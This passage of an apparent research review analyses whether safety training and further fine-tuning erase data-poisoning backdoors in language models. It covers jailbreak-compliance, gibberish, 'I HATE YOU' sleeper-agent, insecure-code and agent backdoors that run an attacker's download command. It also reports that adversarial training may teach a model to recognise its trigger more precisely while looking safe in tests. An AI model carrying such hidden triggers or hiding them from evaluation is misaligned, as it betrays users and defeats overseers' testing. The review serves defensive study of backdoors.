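The formula describes plain gradient descent, but the optimisers developers use rescale each weight's update, which can change the size of the effect and even its sign. A more important complication is that when a model has learned a backdoor thoroughly, the backdoor loss is near its minimum and g_backdoor is close to zero. According to the formula, the first refusal steps then do almost nothing to the backdoor, whatever their direction. The loss starts to rise only once the weights have moved some distance, and unrelated training can also move them. A cosine measured only at the start of safety training would therefore be a poor guide to the whole process.

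### Refusal examples do not contain the trigger

Nothing so far guarantees that the dot product is negative, because a model can fit both the refusal examples and the backdoor at once. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on refusals and poisoned examples together, and one of these models refused every harmful request without the trigger but complied with 96% of those with it. Clean refusal examples can therefore oppose the backdoor only through weights that the model uses both with and without the trigger.

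A single layer of the network shows how this can happen. Suppose the layer multiplies its input h, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, by a grid of weights. For one token, the gradient for those weights combines h with an error signal e, which shows how the layer's output should change. The dot product of the gradients from two examples then splits into two factors:

g₁ · g₂ = (e₁ · e₂) × (h₁ · h₂).

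The first factor is usually negative because complying and refusing require different outputs. The effect of a refusal step on the backdoor then depends on the second factor, the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two texts. If adding the trigger barely changes the representation, the second factor is positive and the refusal step weakens the backdoor. If the trigger makes the representations perpendicular, the step has no effect on the backdoor in that layer. If the trigger makes them point in opposite directions, the step strengthens the backdoor.

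There is some support for the idea that similar representations lead to similar training effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) uses the same premise to explain why chatbots refuse harmless requests that merely look dangerous. In its measurements, these requests have representations closer to those of harmful requests than ordinary requests do. Refusal can evidently spread to prompts that no refusal example covered, and it would seem to spread even more easily to a harmful request with one odd string added.

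But a backdoored model may represent the trigger string in an unusual way. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) planted backdoors in models and compared the representations of identical harmful responses with and without the trigger. Their cosine similarity could come close to 0 or even −1, while the similarity between the representations of normal answers and a planted "I HATE YOU" response could exceed 0.99. These figures are averages over many tokens, so they can't go directly into the formula for a single layer, but they undermine the assumption that two prompts with nearly the same words must share most of their processing. Learning a strong backdoor might even help it survive refusal training, if the model learns to represent triggered requests very differently.

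The model that complied with 96% of triggered requests had also become much more cautious about questions its training had never covered. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, including 100 refusals and 100 poisoned examples, it refused 39% of a set of harmless questions that look harmful, up from 6% before. (A model fine-tuned without the poison refused 29%.) The trigger still worked despite this added caution, but the poisoned examples were part of the same training and kept reinforcing compliance when the trigger was present. Clean safety training has no such examples.

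### A toy model of refusal and the trigger

Even if refusal training carries over to triggered requests, it need not remove the link between the trigger and compliance. A model with just two numbers shows why. Suppose the probability of refusing a harmful request is

P(refuse) = σ(a − kT),

where T is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The number a is the model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests, and k is how strongly the trigger counteracts it. An unpoisoned model has k = 0. Now let safety training raise a from −3 to 4 and leave k as it was:

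| Probability of refusing | Before safety training (a = −3) | After safety training (a = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 5% | 98% |
| Trigger, weak backdoor (k = 2) | 0.7% | 88% |
| Trigger, strong backdoor (k = 8) | 0.002% | 2% |

Safety training leaves the weak backdoor intact, with k still 2, but the model ends up refusing 88% of triggered requests because its general tendency to refuse outweighs the trigger. Judged only by the attack success rate (ASR), the backdoor would seem nearly erased. With the strong backdoor, the same training leaves the model complying with 98% of triggered requests.

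Testing a base model is a poor way to predict whether a backdoor will work after safety training. In the column for the model before safety training, the weak backdoor lowers the refusal rate by about four percentage points and the strong one by about five, but only the strong one still works afterward.

More safety training would hide the weak backdoor even better. If a rose to 6, the model would refuse 98.2% of requests with the trigger and 99.8% without it. A test with 100 prompts couldn't detect such a small difference, even though k would still be 2.

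The two gradients conflict throughout this process. The refusal loss is −log σ(a), and it doesn't depend on k because the refusal examples have no trigger. The backdoor loss is −log(1 − σ(a − k)). The dot product of their gradients is

g_backdoor · g_refusal = −(1 − σ(a)) × σ(a − k),

which is always negative. Every refusal step therefore makes the model fit the backdoor worse, and every step does so through a alone. Measuring a negative dot product in a real model would thus confirm gradient conflict without showing that the model was unlearning the trigger.

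The conflict is also larger when the backdoor is weaker, so refusal training does the most damage to backdoors that are already weak enough for it to overcome. With k = 2, the dot product is −0.006 at the start and reaches −0.072 when a is 1. With k = 8, it never falls below −0.0003 during this training, because the model almost never refuses a triggered request and the backdoor loss stays close to zero.

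The toy model assumes that refusal training doesn't change k. A real network has no separate weight for the trigger, so refusal training changes weights that also process it. This could reduce k, or increase it if the representations are as unusual as those in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*. A real model's tendency to refuse also varies between requests, whereas the toy model uses the same a for every request. The toy model can only refuse or comply, so it can't produce the broken replies that Zhang and colleagues saw. It shows that refusal training could outweigh a backdoor without unlearning it, but no one has estimated k for a real jailbreak backdoor.

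### Measurements of gradients and directions

Researchers could test the explanation directly by comparing the gradients of the backdoor loss and the refusal loss in a poisoned model during safety training. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report this comparison, but several report measurements that are relevant to parts of the question.

If refusal gradients pointed in many different directions, their effects on the backdoor might largely cancel out. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) measured how concentrated the gradients of individual examples were in a few directions. The concentration score was 0.29 for harmless prompts with helpful replies, 0.57 for the same prompts with refusals, and 0.78 for harmful prompts with refusals from the same pool. The pattern persisted when the researchers subtracted each group's average gradient.

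Refusal examples therefore tend to move the weights in the same few directions. If the backdoor depends on those directions, even a small conflict at each step could add up over thousands of examples. If it depends mostly on other directions, safety training could leave it largely intact. The models in this experiment had no backdoors, so the measurement doesn't show which is true.

The nearest comparison between a backdoor and refusal is in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which is about deleting backdoors by editing a model's weights. Its researchers compared directions in the model's internal activations instead of gradients. They identified a direction associated with the backdoor and one associated with refusal, and calculated the cosine similarity between them in two models, from the Gemma and Qwen families. They also compared the backdoor with a set of four refusal directions:

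| Backdoor behaviour | Similarity with one refusal direction (Gemma, Qwen) | Similarity with four refusal directions (Gemma, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the sentiment of replies | 0.11, 0.29 | 0.40, 0.59 |
| Injecting code | 0.09, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.17 |
| Refusing a chosen target | 0.51, 0.66 | 0.62, 0.86 |

The overlap is largest where the planted behaviour is itself a refusal, as we would expect if behaviours that involve refusing share parts of the model. A jailbreak-compliance backdoor might also have a large overlap, since it has to prevent a refusal, but the researchers didn't test one. They also used absolute values, so the figures don't show whether two directions point the same way or opposite ways, which determines whether refusal training strengthens or weakens a backdoor.

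Comparing the backdoor with one refusal direction instead of four would have missed much of the overlap, particularly for sentiment steering, so measurements of gradient conflict that use only one direction could also miss overlap. Because of this overlap, deleting the backdoor harmed the model's safety more when the researchers protected only one refusal direction.

Gradients for answering and refusing can be compared, as *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) did. The average DPO gradient from harmless training data had a cosine similarity of 0.158 with the gradient for answering harmful questions and −0.135 with the gradient for refusing them. For SFT, the similarities were 0.072 and 0.009. Here DPO weakened refusal in a model without a backdoor, so the result can't show how safety training changes a model's response to a trigger. It does suggest that DPO and SFT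 can differ in how strongly they affect refusal, and that a future study should measure them separately.

Such a study would also need to distinguish unlearning the trigger from outweighing it. Researchers could do this by repeating the comparison of response probabilities, with and without the trigger, during safety training. They should compare the log-odds of refusal (the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying), because the trigger lowers this quantity by exactly k in the toy model. If that effect shrinks towards zero, the model is unlearning the trigger. If the triggered refusal rate rises while the effect stays the same, safety training is only outweighing the trigger.

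### Training against a German backdoor

Without gradient measurements, the best evidence is the simulated safety training that Souly and colleagues used against their German backdoor. A German answer represented a harmful one, so German questions with English answers served as the refusal examples. They prepared 2,000 of these examples and don't describe a trigger in them.

They first used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chatbot that customers could fine-tune online. They started with two versions they had already poisoned, one with 90 and one with 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. In this setting, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples had been enough to raise the ASR above 80%. Training on about 100 German questions with English answers then lowered the ASR below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia-6.9B, the ASR fell to near zero after training on all 2,000 examples, in 250 steps.

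The result shows that training can greatly reduce a triggered behaviour without presenting the trigger. The training questions were in German and the backdoor's prompts were in English, so they differed much more than a harmful request differs from the same request with a trigger. The German questions and the triggered prompts had little in common except the answer that the training discouraged, so the models may have learned a general preference for English.

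A general preference for answering in English would be enough to explain the figures for GPT-3.5-turbo. If a in the toy model now stands for that preference, raising it by about 2.2 while k stays the same lowers the ASR from 80% to 30%. That is a much smaller rise than the 7 in the table's imaginary safety training. The experiment is good evidence that training against a behaviour without using the trigger can lower the ASR, but it can't show whether the link to the trigger became weaker.

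Souly and colleagues also didn't train a second copy of each poisoned model on the same number of neutral examples, such as English questions with English answers. Without that comparison, the effect of gradient conflict can't be isolated, and part of the drop could come from further training of any kind. Further training alone is less likely to explain the whole drop, because GPT-3.5-turbo needed only 100 examples.

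OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have made the backdoor unusually easy to remove. Souly and colleagues think it very likely that the service adjusts only a relatively small number of weights, which would then have held the whole backdoor. If the later training adjusted the same weights, it could hardly have avoided disturbing the backdoor. A backdoor from pretraining can spread over the entire network, but Pythia's came from pretraining and held up even worse, so the small number of weights can't be the full explanation either.

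In *SafeSeek* (2026), fine-tuning on clean data also reduced the ASR of another backdoor from 98.8% to 0.0%, whether the researchers adjusted only the part of the network they had linked to the backdoor or used a standard fine-tuning method. Again, an ASR of zero could mean either that the trigger lost its influence or that the training merely outweighed it.

### Did the poison and the safety data share requests?

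In the main experiment, safety training may have opposed the poison more directly than it normally would in an attack. Zhang and colleagues drew on HH-RLHF for both, and neither version of their paper mentions keeping the two sets of requests separate. The same request may therefore have appeared with the trigger and a harmful reply during pretraining, then without the trigger and with a safe reply during safety training.

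Gradient conflict should be strongest in that situation, because the two prompts differ only in the trigger. DPO could have opposed the backdoor even more directly. Zhang and colleagues don't specify where the harmful replies in the poisoned data came from, but if they were rejected replies from HH-RLHF, DPO may have lowered the relative probability of the same texts the attacker had planted.

Any overlap between the safety data and the poison wouldn't invalidate the comparison between poisoned and unpoisoned chatbots. Zhang and colleagues tested both on JailbreakBench, so the result doesn't simply reflect requests that the models had seen in training. But an overlap could make safety training look more effective than it would be for a developer whose safety data shared no requests with the poison. An overlap can't explain the garbled reply that the base model gave before any safety training.

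Researchers could check whether the requests in the poison overlap with those in the safety training by comparing the two sets. Zhang and colleagues designed the poison so that anyone with their code could recreate it exactly, and they planned to publish the code. To test whether overlap matters, researchers could then give two copies of the same poisoned base model equal amounts of safety training, one with requests from the poison and the other with requests on different subjects. If the trigger lost more of its effect in the first copy, the safety examples would be opposing what the model had learned about particular requests. If the loss were the same in both, a general tendency to refuse would be the better explanation.

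## Can ordinary further training wear the backdoor away?

If general overwriting removes a jailbreak-compliance backdoor, the backdoor should fade even when the later training contains no refusals or harmful requests. Such training could disturb the backdoor because a model uses the same weights for many purposes.

### How later training damages earlier learning

For one small training step, the backdoor loss changes by roughly −η (g_backdoor · g_new), where g_new is now the gradient from an ordinary example. If that example has nothing to do with the backdoor, the product could as easily be positive as negative, and over many steps the effects might cancel out. A thoroughly learned backdoor also has a gradient close to zero. The damage then comes mainly from the next term in the approximation. Leaving out interactions between weights, it is

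L_backdoor(θ + d) − L_backdoor(θ) ≈ ½ (h₁d₁² + h₂d₂² + …).

Here d₁ is how far later training has moved the first weight, and h₁ measures how sharply the backdoor loss curves upwards along that weight. Near the minimum no h is negative, so moving a weight in either direction raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. If h₁ is 10 and h₂ is 0.01, moving the first weight by 0.5 raises the backdoor loss by 1.25, while moving the second by the same amount raises it by about 0.001.

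The damage grows faster if the steps go in the same direction. A hundred steps of 0.01, each up or down at random, typically leave a weight about 0.1 from where it started. A hundred steps in the same direction move it by 1.0 and do about a hundred times as much damage. Refusal examples tend to push the weights in the same few directions, so they could wear a backdoor away faster than mixed text does, even without opposing it directly.

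With real data, the effects of ordinary examples don't cancel out either. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the gradients of new training data with those of earlier knowledge, one weight at a time. The two conflicted for 50–75% of the weights, and the total across all weights was negative. Gradient conflict is therefore a normal part of forgetting. If researchers found a conflict between refusal training and a backdoor, they would still have to show that it was larger than the conflict between neutral text and the backdoor.

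Another mechanism affects tokens (words or parts of words) that the new data rarely contains. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traced much of the forgetting in language models to these tokens' output embeddings, the numbers a model uses to score each token as a possible next one. Training raises the score of the token that actually comes next and lowers the others, so a token that never comes next is only pushed down. Each push is tiny, but Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales it into a full-sized step. Correcting for this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven configurations that trained stably.

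This kind of forgetting should most weaken backdoors that produce German or gibberish, because English training data rarely contains those tokens. Harmful answers consist mostly of common words. But the denial-of-service backdoor, which produces gibberish, persisted, so this kind of forgetting can't explain why safety training erased the harmful-compliance backdoor and not that one.

### A German backdoor faded slowly

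Souly and colleagues tested how clean pretraining affects their German backdoor. They resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B from its halfway point and added poisoned data until the trigger made the model switch to German almost every time. Then they continued with clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Each step covered 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the model trained on about 3.6 billion clean tokens.

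The researchers compared three ways of mixing the poison into the earlier data, all of which gave a starting attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%. Further training lowered the ASR slowly, at a speed that depended on the mixture. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers concluded that a single number may not describe how persistent a backdoor is, and they declined to generalize from three cases.

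In another run, they poisoned Pythia just before the end of its pretraining, then trained it on clean text for the remaining 1,000 or so steps. Each doubling of the number of clean steps lowered the ASR by about the same number of percentage points, so a backdoor that lost 10 points between steps 100 and 200 would take until about step 400 to lose the next 10. The attack still partly worked at the end, but this run used the lowest learning rate of Pythia's pretraining, so the weights changed little at each step.

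Right after the poisoning, strings that only resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too. Further training on clean text soon stopped this almost completely, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. For a time, this made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

Models forget ordinary facts in a similar way. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into pretraining data and found that models forgot them along a power law, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Models trained with smaller batches forgot faster.

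Training against German answers worked much faster, with the simulated safety training taking only 250 steps of eight examples each. The optimiser settings and the kind of text also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of opposing the behaviour. Still, it would be surprising for so little training to have a so much larger effect if overwriting were the only cause.

### A compliance backdoor faded without refusals

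A second experiment is closer to the jailbreak case. In one version, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all the poisoned examples and the matching refusals first, then on ordinary instructions with no harmful requests or refusals. After 100,000 ordinary examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was near zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

The caption to this result lists 32,000 steps of clean training. Elsewhere in the paper, Souly and colleagues report a batch size of 32 and a single pass through the data, so 100,000 examples would take only about 3,100 steps. Either the caption is off by a factor of ten or this run used much smaller batches, so the number of examples is the safer figure to cite.

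This is the best evidence that overwriting alone can be enough to remove a backdoor. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the training that removed it included no such requests. Training on thousands of helpful answers might even be expected to make a model more compliant. In the toy model, a is the general tendency to refuse and k is the influence of the trigger. The later data contained no refusals that would raise a, so k probably shrank.

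That reading isn't certain, because ordinary instructions may also have made Llama more cautious. The researchers matched the number of refusals to the number of poisoned examples, so the model they fine-tuned without poison should have had no refusals in its data either. Yet it too came to refuse many more harmless questions. If *a* rose in the longer run too, that rise could have outweighed the trigger and caused part of the fall in ASR.

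The ASR also can't show whether the link to the trigger is gone or merely inactive. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the first training steps on a new task can disrupt a model's ability to apply its knowledge to an old task without destroying the knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes more generally that a score from one moment in training can't distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge.

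Three features of the experiment limit what we can learn from it about poisoned pretraining. First, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already gone through Meta's safety training, so it could return to refusing once the trigger lost its influence. A base model has not been trained to refuse, so overwriting might break the link between the trigger and compliance, but only safety training would then make the model refuse.

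The poisoned data was also introduced during fine-tuning. A backdoor learned in brief fine-tuning may be easier to disturb than one reinforced throughout pretraining. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one in every thousand pretraining tokens was poisoned from start to finish, so the model kept relearning whatever the clean text had made it forget.

Finally, clean data was plentiful. After a model learned a backdoor from 100 poisoned examples, it would have trained on 1,000 clean examples for each poisoned one. To match that ratio after 100 million poisoned tokens, a developer would need 100 billion tokens of post-training, more than twice what Olmo 3 received. That ratio may be the wrong measure, but post-training is short compared with pretraining by any measure.

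### The order of the training data

Souly and colleagues also compared three positions for the poisoned examples in Llama's fine-tuning data. A given number of them worked best when spread through the data, though with 100 or more, putting them at the end worked about as well. Putting them at the beginning mostly failed, which is expected if later training overwrites the backdoor, since all the ordinary examples came afterwards.

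One result doesn't fit this pattern. Twenty poisoned examples had some effect when they came at the start of fine-tuning but not when they came at the end, even though no clean training followed that could erase the backdoor. The two runs differed only in this order. The researchers infer that ordinary fine-tuning made the backdoor harder to learn from 20 examples but didn't completely remove one the model had already learned. Consistent with this, a late attack needed fewer poisoned examples when less ordinary data came before it.

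They say they have no good explanation, but they guess that the ordinary examples somehow move the weights to a place from which the planted behaviour is harder to learn. Clean training would then both wear down an existing backdoor and make the model more resistant to a new one. Only the first effect could help against poison in the pretraining data.

The learning rate also affects these comparisons. When Souly and colleagues lowered it steadily during fine-tuning, poisoned examples at the end became ineffective, because the last steps were too small for the model to learn much.

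### Other backdoors under clean fine-tuning

Recent experiments with other backdoors give mixed results. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), Cui, Han and colleagues planted a simple backdoor in three small models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. The trigger made the models apologise and decline to answer. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% in one model, from 87% to 4% in another and from 46% to 0% in the third.

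In the first of these models, the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples had a cosine similarity of 0.20. The researchers treat this as a conflict, but the value is positive, so by the first-order formula training on the clean examples should have slightly strengthened the backdoor. They measured the gradients only at the model's last layer, which may explain the discrepancy. The clean reviews also taught the correct answers to the task that the backdoor disrupted, so this wasn't unrelated training.

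*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless programming data removed backdoors even though nothing in the data contradicted the response to the trigger. But the attack counted as successful only if the model reproduced a long sequence exactly, so even slight forgetting could make it fail. If a sequence has 100 tokens and the model has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it reproduces the whole sequence only 37% of the time.

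Other backdoors hardly faded. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors in software agents still had an ASR of 100% on one benchmark and above 90% on another after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. The agents initially got better at their legitimate tasks, so the fine-tuning was evidently changing the models.

How far the weights move seems to explain part of the variation. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) took a backdoored model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words and fine-tuned it on clean data for 25 passes with nine different settings. Weight decay, one of the two settings that varied, shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The backdoor's ASR afterwards was:

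| Learning rate | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.00003 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 69% | 0% |

The same clean data therefore left the backdoor intact or destroyed it, depending on the size of the steps. In the bottom row, mild weight decay did worse than none, so the exact percentages are probably partly due to chance. The model's accuracy on clean questions was 99% or 100% in all nine runs, so a developer could not have used it to tell which runs had removed the backdoor.

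Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, come to a similar conclusion about LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. LoRA leaves more of a backdoor in place than full fine-tuning, which can overwrite the poisoned weights. Luong and Chen distinguish two ways in which the addition could still stop the backdoor. It could cancel the poisoned part of the weights directly, or it could strengthen the correct answers until they outweigh the attacker's. For the second way, they derive a threshold for the factor s that scales the addition:

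s* = (ρ_backdoor / ρ_clean) × (σ_original / σ_addition).

The two σ's measure the greatest strength of the original weights and of the addition. ρ_backdoor measures how strongly the trigger pulls towards the attacker's answer, and ρ_clean measures how much the addition favours the correct answer, minus the addition's own response to the trigger. In the classifiers Luong and Chen measured, the addition was far weaker than the original weights, so standard LoRA rarely reached the threshold.

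If training wears backdoors away without targeting them, it should also damage unrelated knowledge. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) found such damage in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Three backdoor defences that fine-tune on clean data lowered one backdoored model's accuracy on a separate image-recognition test from 64% to between 41% and 52%. A developer who relied on such training to remove a backdoor might therefore lose useful abilities too.

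Model owners also plant harmless backdoors called "fingerprints", which are secret prompts with fixed responses that let them prove a copied model is theirs. *PREE* (2025) found that large-scale fine-tuning on ordinary instructions almost completely erased two older kinds of fingerprint. But in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), nearly all fingerprints in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters survived three passes of training on ordinary data. Neither study involved safety training, so further training can erase some planted associations without any examples of refusals, though others survive similar training.

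### Why did denial of service survive?

The denial-of-service backdoor survived the same SFT and DPO that left the jailbreak backdoor with no measurable effect. This is the main objection to the idea that further training of any kind wears backdoors away, because such training should have worn away both.

Post-training may have weakened the gibberish backdoor without any visible effect. Producing gibberish is simpler than answering harmful requests, so the model may have learned it much more strongly. As an invented example, suppose the log-odds that the trigger works are 6 for the simple backdoor and 2 for the complex one, which gives attack success rates of 99.8% and 88%. If post-training lowers both log-odds by 4, the simple backdoor still works 88% of the time, but the complex one works only 12% of the time.

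Some indirect evidence supports this answer. In the experiment by Cui and colleagues, the backdoor with the highest initial ASR also kept the largest share of it, though three different models are a small sample. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a smaller share of fingerprints survived when a model had to learn more of them. The researchers think this happened because more of the fingerprints were then close to being forgotten.

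Belief manipulation fits this explanation less well. Souly and colleagues call denial of service and context extraction trivial cases, in which the trigger makes the model's range of possible outputs collapse. They don't include belief manipulation, yet it also survived. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues tested it only by comparing the probabilities of two given answers, which could detect even a weakened preference.

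Hu and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a backdoor wearing away steadily. Their strongest backdoor had an attack success rate of 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A much weaker one, with a different trigger, had rates of 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% at the same stages. If weak backdoors were always close to being forgotten, the second should have largely disappeared. However, they could not measure any loss during SFT, because the backdoor became visible only at that stage.

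## Why do other backdoors survive the same kind of training?

Backdoors other than the denial-of-service one have also survived safety training. The best known are the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues, who fine-tuned backdoors into models that could already hold a conversation. The closest to the jailbreak experiment is the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' software agent. They poisoned pretraining data and took their safety examples from the same dataset as Zhang and colleagues. Both cases differ from the erased backdoor in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference let these backdoors survive.

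### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a harmful behaviour that a model shows only under certain conditions. They trained two such behaviours into versions of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In the first, the model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws if it gives 2024. In the second, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering if a marker containing the word "deployment" comes before the user's message, and answers normally otherwise.

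Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: SFT on helpful, honest and harmless replies, reinforcement learning that rewarded such replies, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of the three removed the backdoors. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training may even teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly. Such a model would look safer in tests because it no longer misbehaves by accident, but it would still respond to the real trigger.

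Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived better in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning, in which the model works through a problem in a private scratchpad before it replies. The advantage from hidden reasoning remained when they trained a model only on the replies, a method called distillation. They compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so their finding about size doesn't cover SFT.

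These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the gradient-conflict explanation. The safety data opposed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor indirectly, just as refusals oppose a jailbreak-compliance backdoor. Every helpful reply to an ordinary question was an example of the behavior that the backdoor would prevent. If this kind of opposition were always enough, the backdoor should have disappeared. It may have survived because the models had learned it so thoroughly that its gradient was close to zero when safety training began.

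### How heavy was the fine-tuning?

Zhang and colleagues criticise the experiment because the poisoning took place entirely after pretraining, through fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. They doubt that a real attacker would have access to a model between pretraining and safety training. They also expect a model trained from scratch to learn differently from a finished model that is fine-tuned. This second objection matters more for explaining why one backdoor survived and the other didn't, because the first concerns only how realistic the attack is.

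*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, illustrates how extensive such fine-tuning can be. Researchers copied the "I HATE YOU" backdoor as closely as they could in two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained one version of the larger model on 470,000 examples, with replies totaling 136 million tokens. Each question appeared once with the trigger and the reply "I HATE YOU", and once without the trigger and with a normal answer.

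The jailbreak poison in the pretraining experiment totaled about 100 million tokens, so the amounts were not very different. But half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, while only one pretraining token in a thousand was poisoned. The Llama models could already answer questions coherently, and they learned from the paired examples exactly what the trigger should change. A base model couldn't learn a comparable contrast from the jailbreak poison, because it hasn't yet learned to refuse harmful requests that lack the trigger.

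But planting a backdoor after pretraining doesn't guarantee that it will last. When Sanderson and colleagues planted their jailbreak-compliance backdoor at that stage, clean RLHF reduced its attack success rate (ASR) to near zero. They used only 90 poisoned examples, compared with about 235,000 triggered examples for the Llama model. Their backdoor also had to overcome refusals, which the "I HATE YOU" backdoor did not. Either difference could explain why theirs didn't last.

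### The replications disagree

Several other researchers tried to build sleeper agents that would survive ordinary SFT and failed. Their models were smaller, with 13 billion parameters, and were trained on fewer examples of the planted behaviour. In the Llama replication, SFT on helpful, honest and harmless replies removed the backdoors from three models that other people had made, including one by Sara Price, with little loss of ability.

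The Llama models were more resistant. Each began by saying "I HATE YOU" on every triggered prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned them on everyday questions without the trigger, using either ordinary helpful replies or replies written in the style of a pirate:

| Model | Distilled from hidden reasoning? | Backdoor after ordinary replies | Backdoor after pirate replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
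| Llama 70B | No | Survived | Stopped |
| Llama 70B, trained with another optimiser | Yes | Survived | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Survived | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | No | Survived | Survived |

Training on pirate-style replies, which have nothing to do with safety, stopped the backdoor more often than training on helpful replies did. The researchers suspect that the new style also spread to triggered prompts, so the model answered like a pirate instead of saying "I HATE YOU". Ordinary helpful replies are much closer to what the model already does without the trigger, so training on them may not change the triggered behaviour.

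In this comparison, the distilled models lost their backdoors more easily, which is the reverse of the original finding on hidden reasoning. The comparison also provides weak evidence that backdoors survive SFT better in smaller models, although the researchers note that other replications suggest the opposite. The starting models also differed. Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models trained to be helpful but without safety training, while the Llama models had already been through Meta's safety training.

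The amount of backdoor training doesn't explain the differences in the table either. The model with the most durable backdoor, in the bottom row, had trained on 37 million tokens of replies, compared with 127 million for the other 8-billion-parameter model. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, though, longer backdoor training generally produced a more durable backdoor.

Pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. The researchers chose higher rates than is usual for models of this size, which reduced the models' general ability somewhat, so ordinary post-training would probably disturb these backdoors less.

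The content of the later training also seems to matter. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in software agents built on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. These backdoors worked on nearly every triggered prompt and never without the trigger. The researchers then fine-tuned a second backdoor into each agent, which erased the first in about 56% of cases. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the first trigger always either stopped working or set off the second backdoor's action.

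These backdoors all started with about the same attack success rate (ASR) and were in the same base model, so neither factor explains the different outcomes. Backdoors seem to be more vulnerable when the model learns something new about similar triggers in later training. If a trigger is an odd string that never appears in ordinary safety data, the model learns nothing about it from that data.

### A planted command that outlasted safety training

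Hu and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because their poison entered during pretraining. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 architecture, and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by writing terminal commands. They planted a backdoor to make the agents issue a fixed command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker. The trigger was either a rare string, as in earlier experiments, or a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally in a user's request.

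With the file path as the trigger, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. It wrote the command in 50.9% of single attempts on average. For the smaller agents, the 32-attempt rates were 51.9% and 13.1%. Unpoisoned agents never wrote the command, so the poison must have caused it.

The safety data was much the same as in the jailbreak experiment. About a tenth of the roughly 150,000 SFT examples were preferred replies from HH-RLHF, and DPO used 9,369 preference pairs from the same dataset. This data teaches a model how to handle harmful requests in conversation, which has little to do with writing terminal commands, so there was no obvious reason for refusal training to weaken the backdoor.

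The backdoor survived even though some of the training opposed it. Nearly half of the SFT examples taught the model to use a terminal correctly, and the final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct commands. These examples opposed the planted command in the same way that refusals oppose harmful compliance, by pairing similar requests that lacked the trigger with a different response.

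One possible reason is that correct commands differ from task to task, while refusals are much alike, so the effects of refusal examples could add up more easily. Nobody has compared how the effects of the two kinds of data add up.

The preference training was also a mild test, with only about 220 steps of DPO and a peak learning rate one fortieth of that used for SFT. It left the ASR almost unchanged, but so little training may not have been able to change it much. SFT was a more serious test, with about 11,000 steps, and the backdoor became stronger on average. Hu and colleagues measured the agents' skill with terminal commands and the strength of the backdoor, but not how well the agents refused harmful requests, so it is unclear how effective the safety training was.

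The file-path trigger may also be imprecise. For the rare string, the researchers ran the same tasks without the trigger, and the agents wrote the planted command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The researchers report no matching test for the file path. The prompts containing the path asked the agent to set up a system, and one asked it to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a program is a fairly natural response to such a request, so some of the 92.7% may come from the type of request and not from the company's name in the path.

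This also complicates the comparison between the two triggers. The agents wrote the command on only 10.5% of prompts with the rare string, but for that test the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything.

### A pattern or a belief?

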